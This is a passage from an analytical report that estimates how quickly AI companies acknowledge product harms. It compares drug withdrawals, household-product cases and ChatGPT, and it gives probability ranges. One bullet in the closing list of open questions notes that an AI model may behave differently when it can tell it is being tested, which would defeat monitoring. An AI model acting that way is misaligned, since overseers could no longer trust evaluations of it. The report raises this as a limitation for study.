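The answer ranges from 13 to 40 percent for two years and from 23 to 65 percent for five years. Assumptions about the missing harms affect the answer slightly more than the weights do, and better records of past cases might not reveal those harms.

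Some of the figures are probably too low. A company can acknowledge a harm without withdrawing its product, so using drug withdrawals to measure acknowledgement makes it look slower than it was. The household cases include only companies that the commission punished for lateness.

ChatGPT itself is the most relevant case, and including it changes the forecast considerably. Acknowledgement took five months, counting from the emails to OpenAI's leaders. If ChatGPT gets a quarter of the total weight and the middle entry in the table gets the rest, the two-year estimate rises from 25 to 44 percent. But acknowledgement took nearly two and a half years counting from the Belgian report of a death, and with that starting point the estimate falls from 25 to 19 percent. The five-year estimate is 56 percent either way.

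A reasonable central estimate is about 30 percent within two years of the first signal and 50 percent within five. This starts from the middle of the table and adds a little because the bar for acknowledgement is low and OpenAI made a statement fairly quickly. Both figures could easily be 15 percentage points too high or too low.

Counting from the product's release would lower the estimate, because harms take time to detect. Among drugs launched after 1960 and later withdrawn, the median time from launch to first withdrawal was ten years, and a quarter were withdrawn within three. By the same straight-line method, the chance of withdrawal within two years falls from 42 to about 17 percent for these drugs, and the chance within five years falls from 60 to 32 percent.

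The forecaster should then adjust for the type of harm. Onakpoya and colleagues found that drugs which killed people at normal doses stayed on sale for an average of four years after the first reported death, compared with 13 years for drugs that killed through overdose. Perhaps this is because companies and regulators can more easily blame an overdose on the patient. If so, an AI company that can attribute an injury to misuse may also take longer to accept responsibility.

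Required research may shorten the wait for safety action. Doernberg and colleagues found that, among drugs approved after October 2013, those that the FDA had ordered companies to study further received their first safety action in about a third of the time that other drugs took. But as with the cancer drugs, the FDA may have chosen drugs it was already worried about. Chatbot companies have no general duty to do such studies, which is a reason not to raise the estimate because of this finding.

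### Questions that need other evidence

Past cases of late recognition give little or no help with these questions:

- **What share of AI products will prove seriously harmful?** People chose the cases because harm occurred or someone alleged it, and the cohort studies cover only drugs.
- **Is a particular alarm about AI correct?** The forecast assumes that the harm is real. Bendectin shows why a forecaster must estimate that probability separately.
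- **How likely is a sudden catastrophe, and how bad would it be?** Neither Vioxx nor inclined sleepers could have harmed everyone at once.
- **How much damage will people do with AI on purpose?** A criminal who uses a model for cyberattacks is trying to cause harm, and the victims may never have used the product.
- **Can monitoring work on a product that responds to it?** A drug cannot recognize a clinical trial, but an AI model may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it.
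- **Do the benefits of an AI product outweigh its harms?** The lags measure how slowly people recognized injuries and leave out everyone the products helped.
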